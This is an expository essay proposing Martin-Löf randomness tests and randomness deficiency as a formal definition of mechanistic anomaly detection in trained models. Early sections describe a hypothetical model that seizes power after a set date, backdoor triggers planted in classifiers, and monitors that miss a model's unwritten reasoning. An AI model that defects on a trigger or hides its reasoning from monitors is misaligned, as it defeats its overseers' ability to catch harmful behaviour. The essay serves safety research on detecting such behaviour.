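# Algorithmic randomness tests as an account of anomaly detection in trained models

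## Unusual mechanisms in trained models and the idea of a randomness test

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the AI safety problem of flagging cases in which a trained model gives an ordinary-looking output for an unusual internal reason. Researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of "unusual" here. Algorithmic randomness, a branch of mathematics dating from the 1960s, gives an exact definition of when a single object is atypical of the random process supposed to have produced it. An object is atypical if it fails a particular kind of randomness test. Could failing such a test also define "unusual" for a model's internal reasons?

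A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a rule for combining them with an input, such as a sentence or an image, that has been converted to numbers. The rule works in stages, producing intermediate results called activations and, at the last stage, an output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same activations, and anyone who has the weights can record every activation. But the record may contain millions of numbers, and for a large model nobody can yet work out from them why the model produced a given output.

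### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at information that a model holds internally but does not report. In the example, a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the diamond, but the model predicts only pictures. Usually this makes no difference, because the diamond appears on camera in the ordinary way, by light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, or tampers with the cameras, a good model predicts the same picture as before. Its internal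 computation presumably runs differently, since the picture now depends on what the robber did.

Christiano's plan is to find the normal reason on a set of cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still applies in each new case. Nobody has to describe the tampering in advance. More generally, a *mechanism* is a part or pattern of a model's internal computation that helps produce a given behaviour. A *mechanistic anomaly* is a case where the output arises through a different mechanism from the one that produced such outputs on trusted data. Trusted data consists of cases where people have good grounds to think the model worked normally. Christiano also gives a more abstract version, in which a function f runs the model and measures one property of its output. Given a training set D on which f varies around its average, and a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much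 of the gap between f(x*) and the average comes from the same sources as the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from detecting strange inputs. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan a simple example in 2023. A model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any in its training data, but there is no anomaly if it adds them by the same algorithm. An anomaly can also occur without a strange input. In one of Christiano's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. A language model may write that line because it lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. Both prompts may look ordinary, and the wrong answer may be the same word for word. If every wrong answer in the trusted cases came from the model lacking the right one,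 an answer that came from representing the character as ignorant would be a mechanistic anomaly.

It can be unclear whether a model is using a new mechanism. Filan proposed a model that checks the date at every step, behaves well before day 50 and seizes power after it. Day 50 could count as an anomaly, or as the same mechanism (check the date, then act) giving a new result. Xu argued that any explanation of the good behaviour in training must rely on the check always giving the same result, so the explanation no longer holds on day 50 and the case should be flagged. But Xu conceded that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encountered the year 2024. Both verdicts depend on what the explanation includes, and so far we have only intuition to decide that.

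### Where the idea stands

In June 2026 Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC writing in a personal capacity, reported that nobody had turned the hope for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it. He wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models perform well. Christiano, who returned as executive director in August 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC had also spent little time recently on a closely related idea, which is to define a training objective by the causes of what people observe and not just by the observations. He expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

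Researchers run experiments on detecting anomalous mechanisms without a definition of one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger. For example, an image classifier may answer "airplane" because of the wings or because of a trigger such as a small checkerboard in the corner. The experimenter knows which mechanism is anomalous and can easily check whether a detector works. Keenan and colleagues still write that there is no principled way to tell normal mechanisms from anomalous ones.

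The AI company Anthropic now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more.

### False alarms, p-values and bits

Statisticians have long flagged odd objects without knowing what was wrong with them. Xu's comparison is a factory. Nobody there can define a bad widget, but the average widget is fine, so inspectors measure each one and pull out those that lie several standard deviations from the mean. The formal version starts from a *null distribution*, P, the probability distribution that describes what is normal. The inspector fixes a score before looking at the object, with higher scores for more suspicious objects. The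 *p-value* of an object is the probability that a fresh draw from P would score at least as high. A *false alarm* is a flag on an object that did come from P, and an inspector who flags only p-values of 1/1000 or less raises false alarms on at most one normal object in a thousand. (A p-value of 1/1000 does not mean that the object has one chance in a thousand of being normal. That would depend on how common abnormal objects are.)

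The improbability of an event with probability p can be measured as −log₂ p bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. A coin landing heads has an improbability of 1 bit, a one-in-1,024 event has 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million event has about 20.

For a model, the null distribution would have to come from trusted data. Xu suggests that a detector with a million trusted samples could flag every mechanism absent from them with a false alarm rate of only about one in a million, as long as new cases come from the same distribution. That rate is about right if there are few normal mechanisms, but far too low if there are many. If there were a million equally common normal mechanisms, each would be missing from a million samples with probability about 1/e, so the detector would flag about 37% of new normal cases. The false alarm rate also depends on how finely mechanisms are distinguished.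 If any difference in activations counted as a different mechanism, the detector would flag nearly every new input.

### Two strings of twenty bits

The same difficulty shows up in a much smaller setting. Suppose someone claims to have tossed a fair coin twenty times, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and reports one of these results:

`00000000000000000000`

`11010011100010110010`

Most people would doubt the claim for the string of zeros and accept it for the other string. Yet each string has probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, and some string had to come up. Vitányi's *Randomness* calls this a gap in classical probability theory, which describes whole sets of outcomes and provides no way to classify an individual sequence as random.

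P-values alone do not solve this problem, because they depend on which test the inspector chooses. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a test that counts the zeros at the start of a string and rejects randomness at the level 2⁻ᵐ if there are m of them. Under this test, the string of zeros gets a p-value of 2⁻²⁰, while the irregular string starts with a 1 and gets a p-value of 1. But another inspector could choose a score that is 1 for exactly `11010011100010110010` and 0 for everything else, which would give the irregular string a p-value of 2⁻²⁰.

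Nobody would have picked that score before the coin was tossed, but ruling out every score chosen in hindsight would exclude too much. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, retells an example from the mathematician Leonid Levin. In thirty consecutive elections the ruling party wins 99-point-something per cent of the vote, and in every second election the next digit agrees with the digits of π. If the digits were random, fifteen such matches would have probability 10⁻¹⁵. An observer would surely be justified in suspecting the results, even though no one would have thought to check for π beforehand.

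Gács and Vitányi both point out that Laplace had already seen the solution: regular sequences are so much rarer than irregular ones that an observer can bet on all of them in advance and still come out ahead. Kolmogorov later defined "regular" as "having a short description". There are only 1,023 binary programs shorter than 10 bits, and each prints at most one string, so at most 1,023 of the 1,048,576 strings of length twenty have a program that short. An inspector who flags all of these strings raises a false alarm less than once in a thousand random draws.

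### Description length and the choice of machine

Defining "short description" exactly requires a fixed machine to read the descriptions. A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. Its programs here are *prefix-free*, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends without an end marker. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

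Prefix-free programs are slightly longer than ordinary ones. Gács gives the bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log₂ n + c for a string of n bits, where the logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits that mark the end. But the prefix-free requirement ensures that the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x is at most 1, so 2^(−K(x)) can be treated as a probability. Randomness deficiency, the score that compares K(x) with the improbability of x under P, depends on this inequality.

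When K(x | y) is applied to a model's activations x, the result depends heavily on the choice of y. If y contains both the weights and the input, K(x | y) is low on normal and abnormal runs alike, because a short program can compute the activations from the weights and input. A useful test must therefore condition on something that does not fully determine the activations.

A string's complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. By the invariance theorem, K on the chosen machine exceeds K on any other machine F by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that simulates F, and this constant is the same for every x. It is negligible when comparing twenty million zeros with twenty million coin tosses, but it matters for twenty-bit strings, because one can build a universal machine on which the irregular string above has a one-bit program. The choice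 of machine can also matter for long records. If complexities on two reasonable machines differ by a few hundred bits, any flag that rests on a margin of 20 bits can be raised on one machine and not on the other, however long the record.

This gives some support to the sceptical argument in *Remarks on "Random Sequences"* (2012) that the verdict of such a test depends on the concepts used to describe the data, and that no sequence is atypical, since all sequences of a given length are equally probable. On this view, an endless run of heads is suspicious only because there are rival hypotheses, such as a person controlling the coin, and the best response is to inspect the device. Vitányi's account supplies a rival hypothesis for every string, namely that a computer produced it by running a randomly chosen program. If a string x has n bits and its shortest program has l bits, such a computer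 is about 2^(n−l) times as likely to produce x as n coin tosses are. A large saving in length is therefore evidence of a cause, even if nobody has guessed what the cause is. But the account still requires a justified choice of computer, and the sceptic is right about small savings.

### Listing without deciding

Another distinction, between computing a set and listing it, separates the ideal test from anything that runs on a computer. An algorithm *computes* a set if it can correctly decide, in finite time, whether any given object belongs to it. It *lists* a set if it prints the members one after another, so that every member eventually appears and no non-member ever does. The strings that have a program shorter than 10 bits are easy to list by running all such programs, one step of each in turn, and printing their outputs. In general, though, a string that has not appeared after a year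 may still appear later, because some short program is still running and may yet stop. For the same reason, an algorithm can approach K(x) from above but, as Gács notes, cannot determine how close it has come. A detector built this way could establish that a string is anomalous, but could never establish that a string is normal.

### The proposal

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf combined these ideas in tests whose suspicious sets need only be listable. According to *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026), the resulting notion unites stable frequencies, independence, incompressibility and typicality in one rigorous concept for infinite sequences. To apply the idea to a trained model, let x be a record of the model's internal computation on one input, and let P describe such records on trusted data. The case would be a mechanistic anomaly if x fails a randomness test against P, but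 this would not determine whether the case is harmful.

No published work seems to apply Martin-Löf's tests wholesale to the internals of a network, so the link is a proposal assembled from related work. The closest is *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025), which concerns outliers in general and treats a Martin-Löf test as a combination of all computable anomaly scores. Winer remarks that any strange property of a model shows up as a lower Kolmogorov complexity. This applies to the model as a whole, whereas a detector has to judge single runs of a model with fixed weights. The step from whole models to single runs has to be worked out separately, as does the choice of x and P.

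## Martin-Löf tests and the price of a stronger test

A statistician usually picks one false alarm rate and one matching suspicious set. A Martin-Löf test has a suspicious set for each of the rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each flag has a strength. In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) defined such tests for strings of fair coin tosses and then for any computable null distribution P, meaning one whose probabilities an algorithm can calculate as accurately as needed. Computers store activations as strings of bits, so the definition also applies to a record of activations once someone supplies P.

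### The definition

A Martin-Löf test for P is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, … that meets three conditions:

1. The sets are nested: every object in Uₘ₊₁ is also in Uₘ.
2. Under P, the set Uₘ has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.
3. A single program lists every pair (m, x) for which x is in Uₘ.

The *level* of an object is the largest m for which Uₘ contains it, or 0 if no set does. An object at level 10 therefore belongs to a set that contains at most one normal object in 1,024.

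Without the limit on probability, a test could put every object in every set, and levels would have no connection to false alarms. Requiring only that the probabilities shrink towards zero would exclude that test, but an inspector who saw a flag at level 10 would not know whether the test flags one normal object in a thousand at that level or one in three.

The limit also means that an object's level can never exceed its improbability in bits, since any set that contains the object is at least as probable as the object itself. Twenty zeros in a row have an improbability of 20 bits under a fair coin, so a test can place them as high as level 20. If the coin instead lands 0 nine times in ten, their probability is 0.12, and no test can place them above level 3.

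Nesting is the least important requirement. *Universality, Optimality, and Randomness Deficiency* (Hölzl and Shafer, 2014) leaves it out of the definition of a test and treats it as an extra property that some tests have. Without it, an object could be in U₁₀ but not in U₉. This is awkward but easy to repair by replacing each Uₘ with the union of all the later sets, Uₘ₊₁, Uₘ₊₂ and so on. The probabilities of those later sets add up to at most 2⁻ᵐ, the new sets are nested, and any object flagged at level m in the old test is flagged at level m − 1 in the new one, a loss of one bit.

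The third condition, which *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) calls uniformity, requires a single program for all the levels. An infinite sequence of coin tosses fails a test if it lies in all of the test's sets. For any infinite sequence, let Uₘ contain every sequence that shares its first m bits. Each Uₘ has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and a program could describe it by storing those m bits. If each level could have its own program, every sequence would fail a test made to fit it, and none would count as random. A single program for all the levels has to produce the whole sequence, which is possible only if the sequence is computable. The binary digits of π are computable and fail such a test, but almost all sequences of coin tosses are not computable, so no such test can be built for them.

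### How many strings each level can flag

For a fair coin, all 2ⁿ strings of length n are equally probable, so a set with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ can contain at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of them. Each additional bit of strength therefore halves the number of strings that a test can flag.

With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and level 10 has room for 1,024 of them. The test from the previous section that counts zeros at the start of a string fills every level, because exactly 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ strings begin with m zeros. Martin-Löf's own example flags a string at level m if its number of ones is too far from n/2, with the cut-off as close to n/2 as the limit permits. This test usually leaves some room unused, because it has to flag all strings with the same number of ones or none of them.

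| Level | Most strings allowed | Flagged for zeros at the start | Flagged for the number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 524,288 | 275,960 (at most 7 ones, or at least 13) |
| 5 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 12,392 (at most 4, or at least 16) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 422 (at most 2, or at least 18) |
| 15 | 32 | 32 | 2 (none, or 20) |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two tests catch different strings. A string of ten zeros followed by ten ones reaches level 10 on the first test and level 0 on the second, because it has as many ones as zeros. A string with only two ones, in the sixth and sixteenth places, reaches level 5 on the first test and level 11 on the second.

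The limit on how many strings a level can hold applies to anomalies too. If tampering with a model could produce any of 5,000 different twenty-bit records, no test could flag all of them above level 7, because level 8 has room for only 4,096. A test could flag only a smaller set of these records at higher levels. Longer records leave much more room, so 5,000 hundred-bit records would all fit at level 87.

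Longer strings also make small deviations easier to detect. Martin-Löf notes that the cut-off for how far the number of ones can be from n/2 grows only as the square root of n. For a million tosses, the test flags a string at level 10 once the number of ones is about 1,650 away from 500,000, a deviation of a third of one per cent.

### One test that includes all the others

An inspector who does not know what kind of anomaly to expect would like to run every test at once. But flagging whatever any test flags would break the limit, because for every twenty-bit string there is a hindsight test, like the one in the previous section, that puts it at level 20. Such a test meets all three conditions. Requiring a program does not exclude it, because every finite string is computable. Martin-Löf's construction includes such tests but penalizes nearly all of them too heavily for them to matter.

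The first step is to put all tests in a numbered list. An algorithm cannot tell in general whether a program will list a valid test, since the program may list one string too many after any amount of valid output. Martin-Löf therefore runs all programs side by side and checks their output as it appears. When a program lists the pair (m, x), the checking procedure adds x to level m and to every lower level, unless this would push a level over its limit. In that case, it rejects the pair and ignores all later output from that program. This leaves valid tests unchanged and cuts the output of every other program back to a valid test. For a general P, the procedure has to compare probabilities that it can only approximate. Martin-Löf therefore requires each probability to be strictly less than 2⁻ᵐ, because a true strict inequality can be confirmed after finitely many steps of approximation.

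The second step combines the tests. At level m, the universal test contains:

- everything that test 1 flags at level m + 1,
- everything that test 2 flags at level m + 2,
- and in general everything that test i flags at level m + i.

These sets have probabilities of at most 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹, 2⁻ᵐ⁻², 2⁻ᵐ⁻³ and so on, so their union has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. The unions for successive m are nested, and one program can list them by running all the tests in turn, so they also form a Martin-Löf test.

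Any string that test i places at level k is at level k − i or higher in the universal test, so including test i this way loses at most i bits of its strength, whatever the string. Suppose the test for zeros at the start is number 5 in the list and the test on the number of ones is number 8. Twenty zeros reach level 20 on the first and level 19 on the second, so the universal test places them at level 15 or higher. Ten zeros followed by ten ones reach level 10 on the first test, which guarantees only level 5 in the universal test. There are over a million hindsight tests for strings of length twenty, and a test numbered 20 or above cannot raise any such string even to level 1.

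The construction works only because every test must have a program. Without that requirement, no test U could be universal. At most half of the strings of each length are in U₁, so for every length n we could pick a string outside U₁ and define a new test that places it at level n. U gives all of these strings level 0, so it falls short of the new test by an amount that grows without limit, and no constant covers the difference. Requiring programs prevents this because programs can be numbered, which gives each test a finite constant.

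### Sharing the cost differently

A penalty of i bits for test i is only one way to divide the available probability. Any computable list of whole-number penalties c₁, c₂, c₃, … works, as long as the sum of 2^(−cᵢ) is at most 1. For example, the penalty for test i could be 1 + 2 log₂ i, rounded up. The penalty for test 2 then rises from 2 bits to 3, but the penalty for test 1,000 falls from 1,000 bits to 21. For strings of length 20, the first 512 tests can now contribute, compared with the first 19 before.

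The difference is larger for long strings. If 51% of a million tosses are ones, the test that counts ones gives a level of about 290. If that test is number 1,000 in the list, the original penalty cancels all of this evidence, while the new penalty leaves about 270 bits.

An inspector with a finite collection of tests can also apply the same penalty to each one, which is 10 bits for a thousand tests. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. An equal penalty is impossible with infinitely many tests because their false alarm rates would sum to infinity, so some tests must have smaller penalties than others.

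Shen (2020), in *Randomness Tests*, explains how to correct a test's result for the length of the test's description. There are at most about 2ᵏ tests with descriptions of k bits, so about k bits should be subtracted from the improbability that such a test finds. This is also a fair way to treat patterns that someone notices only afterwards. In the 2014 referendum in Sevastopol, Crimea, officials reported 306,258 registered voters, 274,101 ballots and 262,041 votes for joining Russia. Turnout was 89.5% and the share of "yes" votes was 95.6%, both as close to those round figures as whole numbers of votes allow. If the final digits were effectively random, both percentages would be this round about once in 84,000 times, an improbability of 16 bits. Nobody had announced a test for round percentages in that referendum, so some of those bits have to be subtracted for the choice of pattern. Shen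 reports a rough estimate that the probability after such a correction is at most 0.1%, which leaves about 10 bits.

But these prices, like Kolmogorov complexity, depend on the language used. Shen expects that a real standard for statistical tests would need a language suited to its subject, and knows of no serious attempt to build one. For a trained model, that language would determine whether a test for a pattern in one layer's activations has a lower price than a test for a pattern spread over many layers, though Martin-Löf's theorem applies either way.

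### Sharp verdicts for infinite sequences only

None of these choices affects which infinite sequences count as random. Martin-Löf calls an infinite sequence random with respect to P if its level on a universal test is finite. A sequence that fails some test has an infinite level on that test, and it also has an infinite level on every universal Martin-Löf test, because moving to the universal test lowers the level by at most a finite constant. For a given P, the line between random and non-random sequences is therefore sharp, and the non-random ones together have probability zero.

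Two tests can draw the same line between random and non-random infinite sequences and still differ by an unlimited number of bits. Hölzl and Shafer call a test "universal" if it catches every non-random infinite sequence, and "optimal" if it also loses at most a fixed number of bits to any given test. Skipping every second level of a universal test can leave it universal but remove the fixed limit on its losses. A detector that grades finite records needs an optimal test, which Martin-Löf constructed.

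Knowing whether an infinite sequence is random also gives no information about any finite part of it. As Hölzl and Shafer point out, changing a finite beginning never affects whether a sequence is random. A random sequence would still be random if its first million bits were replaced with zeros, even though an inspector who saw only those bits would rightly reject the coin.

Finite strings have only degrees of randomness. Every string of length n has a level between 0 and n, and Martin-Löf calls a string random if its level is "low". As with universal machines, two universal tests can differ by a constant of any size. Moving one string's hindsight test to the front of the list, where the penalty is 1 bit, would place that string at level n − 1 or above. Records of a model's activations are also finite, so we can use the theory to grade them by how atypical they are, once P and the list of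 tests are fixed, but it provides no threshold at which a record becomes an anomaly.

The choice of threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Shen makes this point about ordinary statistics, where 72 researchers proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, which raises it from 4.3 to 7.6 in bits. Shen regards both numbers as arbitrary and argues that the threshold should be stricter when a wrong decision would have more serious consequences. For a detector, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed anomalies, so the owner of the diamond might accept a low threshold if checking the vault by hand is easy.

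### Is this the right class of tests?

Martin-Löf described his requirement that a program list the sets as "the weakest requirement we can imagine", and remarked that the tests statisticians use are much simpler. Claus-Peter Schnorr objected in 1971 that the requirement is too weak. According to *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* (Zaffora Blando, 2015), Schnorr held that a departure from randomness has physical meaning only if someone could establish it by computable methods. In a Martin-Löf test, an algorithm can approximate the probability of Uₘ from below, but the probability may not be computable. Schnorr proposed using only tests in which it is. Franklin and Porter note that this probability is customarily set at exactly 2⁻ᵐ.

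Suppose a program has listed 900 strings of length twenty at level 10. Under Martin-Löf's definition, it may have finished, or it may still list up to 124 more, so the inspector cannot clear any of the remaining strings. An inspector who knows that the set contains exactly 1,024 strings can wait until all of them have appeared and then clear the rest.

Schnorr's class has no universal test, though. A universal Schnorr test would have to reject every computable sequence, since each one fails some Schnorr test. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness*, every Schnorr test has some computable sequence that passes it. The encyclopedia's main objection is that some sequences pass all of Schnorr's tests even though a computable rule for choosing which tosses to bet on would win against them. This conflicts with Richard von Mises's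 older idea of randomness, under which no such rule can win against a random sequence.

Zaffora Blando makes a different reply. If people must be able to carry out the tests in practice, requiring computability is not strict enough, because a computable test may take longer than anyone can wait. Schnorr's argument would then require tests that run in a reasonable time. If some idealisation is acceptable instead, it is unclear why Martin-Löf's should be ruled out.

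Other critics think Martin-Löf's class of tests is too small. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024) cites a 1972 proposal by Müller to weaken the requirements further, because some sequences that pass all of Martin-Löf's tests are computable in the limit: an algorithm can guess each bit and revise the guess finitely many times before getting it right. Osherson and Weinstein made a similar objection in 2008. They preferred a definition that keeps the listing program but requires only that the probabilities of the sets tend to zero, at any speed. That definition excludes all sequences computable in the limit, but it loses the link between a level and a false alarm rate.

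Defenders of Martin-Löf randomness often point out that definitions based on tests, compression and betting all pick out the same sequences. Zaffora Blando finds this less impressive because several rival notions now also have multiple equivalent definitions, and concludes that no single notion captures everything mathematicians mean by randomness. This conclusion seems right for infinite sequences.

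The dispute matters less for finite records. Every set of twenty-bit strings is finite and therefore computable, so Schnorr's restriction excludes no pattern at that length. For a detector, it matters more whether the levels correspond to false alarm rates and whether one test can include all the others, up to a constant shift in level. Martin-Löf's definition provides both, so it is the better standard for judging detectors, though Schnorr's tests are closer to what a working detector could use.

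## Randomness deficiency as a single anomaly score

Martin-Löf's universal test grades an object by comparing it with every test on a numbered list. Randomness deficiency gives a very similar grade through a formula that mentions no tests:

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P*)

Here P* is a shortest program that computes the null distribution P. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* proposes δ as a general measure of how anomalous a single observation is. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (Epstein, 2022) models outliers in almost the same way.

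The first term, −log₂ P(x), is the improbability of x in bits. It is also approximately the length of the code word for x in the best code for draws from P, which has short code words for common objects and long ones for rare objects. The second term is the length of the shortest description of x in any code, for a reader who already has P*. The difference, δ, is the number of bits saved by using some regularity in x that P does not predict. A typical draw from P has a δ near 0. No object has a δ far below 0, because its shortest description is never much longer than its code word in the code designed for P.

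The regularity need not be obvious. Vitányi's *Algorithmic Chaos* gives the string `01000110110000010100111001`, which looks like 26 coin tosses but lists the binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. At 26 bits, the saving from compression is too small to mean much. If the list continued for 26 million bits, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits could still print it, and its δ under a fair coin would be close to 26 million.

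The second term includes P* because P may take many bits to describe. For a trained model, P has to capture all the patterns in the activations on trusted data. Without P*, the description of x might have to include those patterns. Gács gives a bound showing that this can add as many as K(P) bits, which could hide a real anomaly. Using a shortest program for P, rather than any program for it, removes some small error terms.

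### The limit on false alarms

The average value of 2^δ under P is at most 1. To prove this, substitute the formula for δ and cancel P(x):

Σ P(x) · 2^δ(x) = Σ P(x) · 2^(−K(x | P*)) / P(x) = Σ 2^(−K(x | P*)) ≤ 1

The last step holds because the programs are prefix-free. The objects with δ(x) ≥ m have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ, because each has a 2^δ of at least 2ᵐ and a higher total probability would push the average of 2^δ above its upper bound of 1. An inspector who flags every object with a δ of 20 or more therefore raises false alarms on at most about one normal object in a million.

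Gács explains this bound through betting. Anyone who claims that x comes from P should be willing to sell a one-dollar ticket that pays t(x) dollars, as long as the average payout under P is at most one dollar. The payout t(x) = 2^δ meets this condition. In Levin's example of the thirty elections, this ticket would pay about 10¹⁵ dollars, up to a constant factor, even though the bet does not mention π.

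### p-tests and e-tests

The proof shows that δ satisfies a stricter condition than a Martin-Löf test has to. A *p-test* is a score that reaches 2ᵐ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, for every m. An *e-test* is a non-negative score whose average under P is at most 1. Every e-test is also a p-test, by the argument just given, but some p-tests are not e-tests. For example, we get a valid p-test by giving a twenty-bit string that starts with exactly m zeros a score of 2ᵐ. Its average score is 11, because each m from 0 to 19 adds 1/2 and the string of twenty zeros adds 1.

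A p-test can therefore give higher scores for the same false alarm rate. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* describes a standard way to convert p-tests into e-tests. The conversion turns a p-value of 1/1000 into a score of about 21, which reduces 10 bits of evidence to 4.4. For a p-value of one in a million, it reduces 20 bits to about 12.

In return, e-tests are easier to combine. The average of several e-tests is always an e-test, even when the tests are strongly dependent. If ten e-tests all give a score of 1,000, so does their average. If ten p-tests all give a score of 1,000, the Bonferroni correction divides the highest score by ten, which leaves 100. The e-test version also has a simpler formula, and under suitable assumptions it splits into a separate score for each mechanism.

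The choice between an e-test and a p-test matters little for strong anomalies. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic Tests and Randomness with Respect to a Class of Measures*, prove that for an infinite sequence with an e-test deficiency of d bits, the universal p-test gives at most about 2 log₂ d bits more, plus a constant. For a deficiency of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 20 bits plus the constant. They left open whether the two tests can rank sequences in opposite orders by ever larger margins.

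Other definitions of deficiency lie between these two. In *Relations between randomness deficiencies*, Novikov (2016) orders five of them for infinite sequences and reduces the largest possible gap to just over log₂ d bits, plus a constant. He also proves that some adjacent definitions can differ by more than log₂ d plus any constant chosen in advance, so no fixed number of bits bounds the differences between definitions. Anyone who reports a deficiency of 15 bits should say which definition they used.

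### Why δ catches what other e-tests catch

An e-test Λ designed for a particular kind of anomaly must be *lower semicomputable*, meaning that an algorithm can approach its values from below without necessarily bounding the remaining error. δ also has this property if P is computable, because an algorithm can approach K from above.

Let Q(x) = P(x) · Λ(x). Since Λ averages at most 1 under P, the values of Q add up to at most 1, so Q is a probability distribution, possibly with some probability missing. Λ(x) is then the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), so every e-test compares P with some alternative distribution Q.

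The next step turns Q into a code. As the algorithm finds higher and higher values for Q(x), we can reserve shorter and shorter code words for x. We never run out of code words, because Q never adds up to more than 1. A program can describe x by describing Q and then giving the code word, so K(x | P*) is at most −log₂ Q(x) + K(Q | P*) + c, where c depends only on the machine. Substituting this into the formula for δ gives:

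δ(x) ≥ log₂ Λ(x) − K(Q | P*) − c

So δ can be lower than any other e-test by at most the length of that test's description plus a constant c. If a test gives 40 bits of evidence and its description is 25 bits long, δ is at least 15 − c. Vitányi also concludes that when all members of a finite set are equally probable, an object with low deficiency has every simple property that nearly all members of the set have.

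### Three cases where likelihood misleads

A common anomaly score is −log₂ P(x) alone, which is high for objects with low probability or, for continuous data, low probability density. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* discusses several cases where this score fails.

Suppose an activation follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we record it to 30 binary places. Under a likelihood score, 0 is the most normal value. But the probability of recording exactly 0 is about 2⁻³¹, and 0 has a very short description, so its δ is about 31 bits minus a constant. A value such as 0.7134… with no pattern in its digits is about equally improbable, but it takes about 31 bits to describe, so its δ is near 0. Ordinary outliers also get high scores, since a value ten standard deviations from the mean has a δ of at least about 65 bits, up to a constant.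 This assumes that the activation is Gaussian. Many networks contain units that output exactly 0 on a large share of normal inputs. For those units, a correct P would give 0 a high probability, and δ would not flag it.

The second case is a set of sensors stuck at one value. Suppose there are 20 independent sensors, each with 1,024 equally probable readings. Every combination of readings has an improbability of 200 bits, so they cannot be distinguished by likelihood, and no single reading is odd. But if all 20 sensors show 517, a description needs only 10 bits for the number and a short instruction to repeat it, so δ is almost 190 bits.

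The third case is a word of m bits in which each bit is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. If a share q of the bits are ones, δ is at least about m times the *Kullback-Leibler distance* between q and p, minus a term that grows like log m. This distance is

KL(q ‖ p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and it equals the number of bits per symbol that someone wastes, on average, by using a code designed for p when the true frequency is q. For 1,000 bits with p = 0.1, the main quantities are as follows.

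| Number of ones | Improbability of the word (bits) | Bits needed to pick it out among words with as many ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| 50 | 310 | 282 | 28 |
| 100 | 469 | 464 | 5 |
| 200 | 786 | 717 | 69 |

A description must also state the number of ones, which takes up to 10 more bits, so the differences slightly overstate what δ can guarantee. Likelihood ranks the word with no ones as the most normal, and a word with 50 ones as more normal than a typical word with 100. By contrast, δ gives high scores to words with too few or too many ones.

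Several existing detectors flag data that compress unusually badly. δ can flag such data too, because it compares an object's description length with the improbability of that same object, not with the description length of a typical one. In the table, the word with 200 ones in irregular places needs over 700 bits, where a typical word needs about 469, but its improbability is 786 bits, so its δ is high. Under a fair coin, every 1,000-bit word has an improbability of 1,000 bits, so a word can be anomalous only by compressing well.

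### Recoding the data

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) raises a more basic objection to density scores, arguing that they can fail even if the detector's model of P is perfect. It starts from the premise that a reversible change of format should not affect whether something is an anomaly, because the new format contains the same information. But such a change can alter densities. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, all its values have the same density. If we record x² instead, small values crowd together, and the point that used to be 0.01 has a hundred times the density of the point at 1.

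Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For nearly any assignment of scores to points, some reversible recoding makes each point's density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. In one of their examples, black pixels are about a thousand times as common as white ones but are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space, so the two have the same density. A density score therefore misses the white pixels, which stand out to the eye, and flags a particular dark grey.

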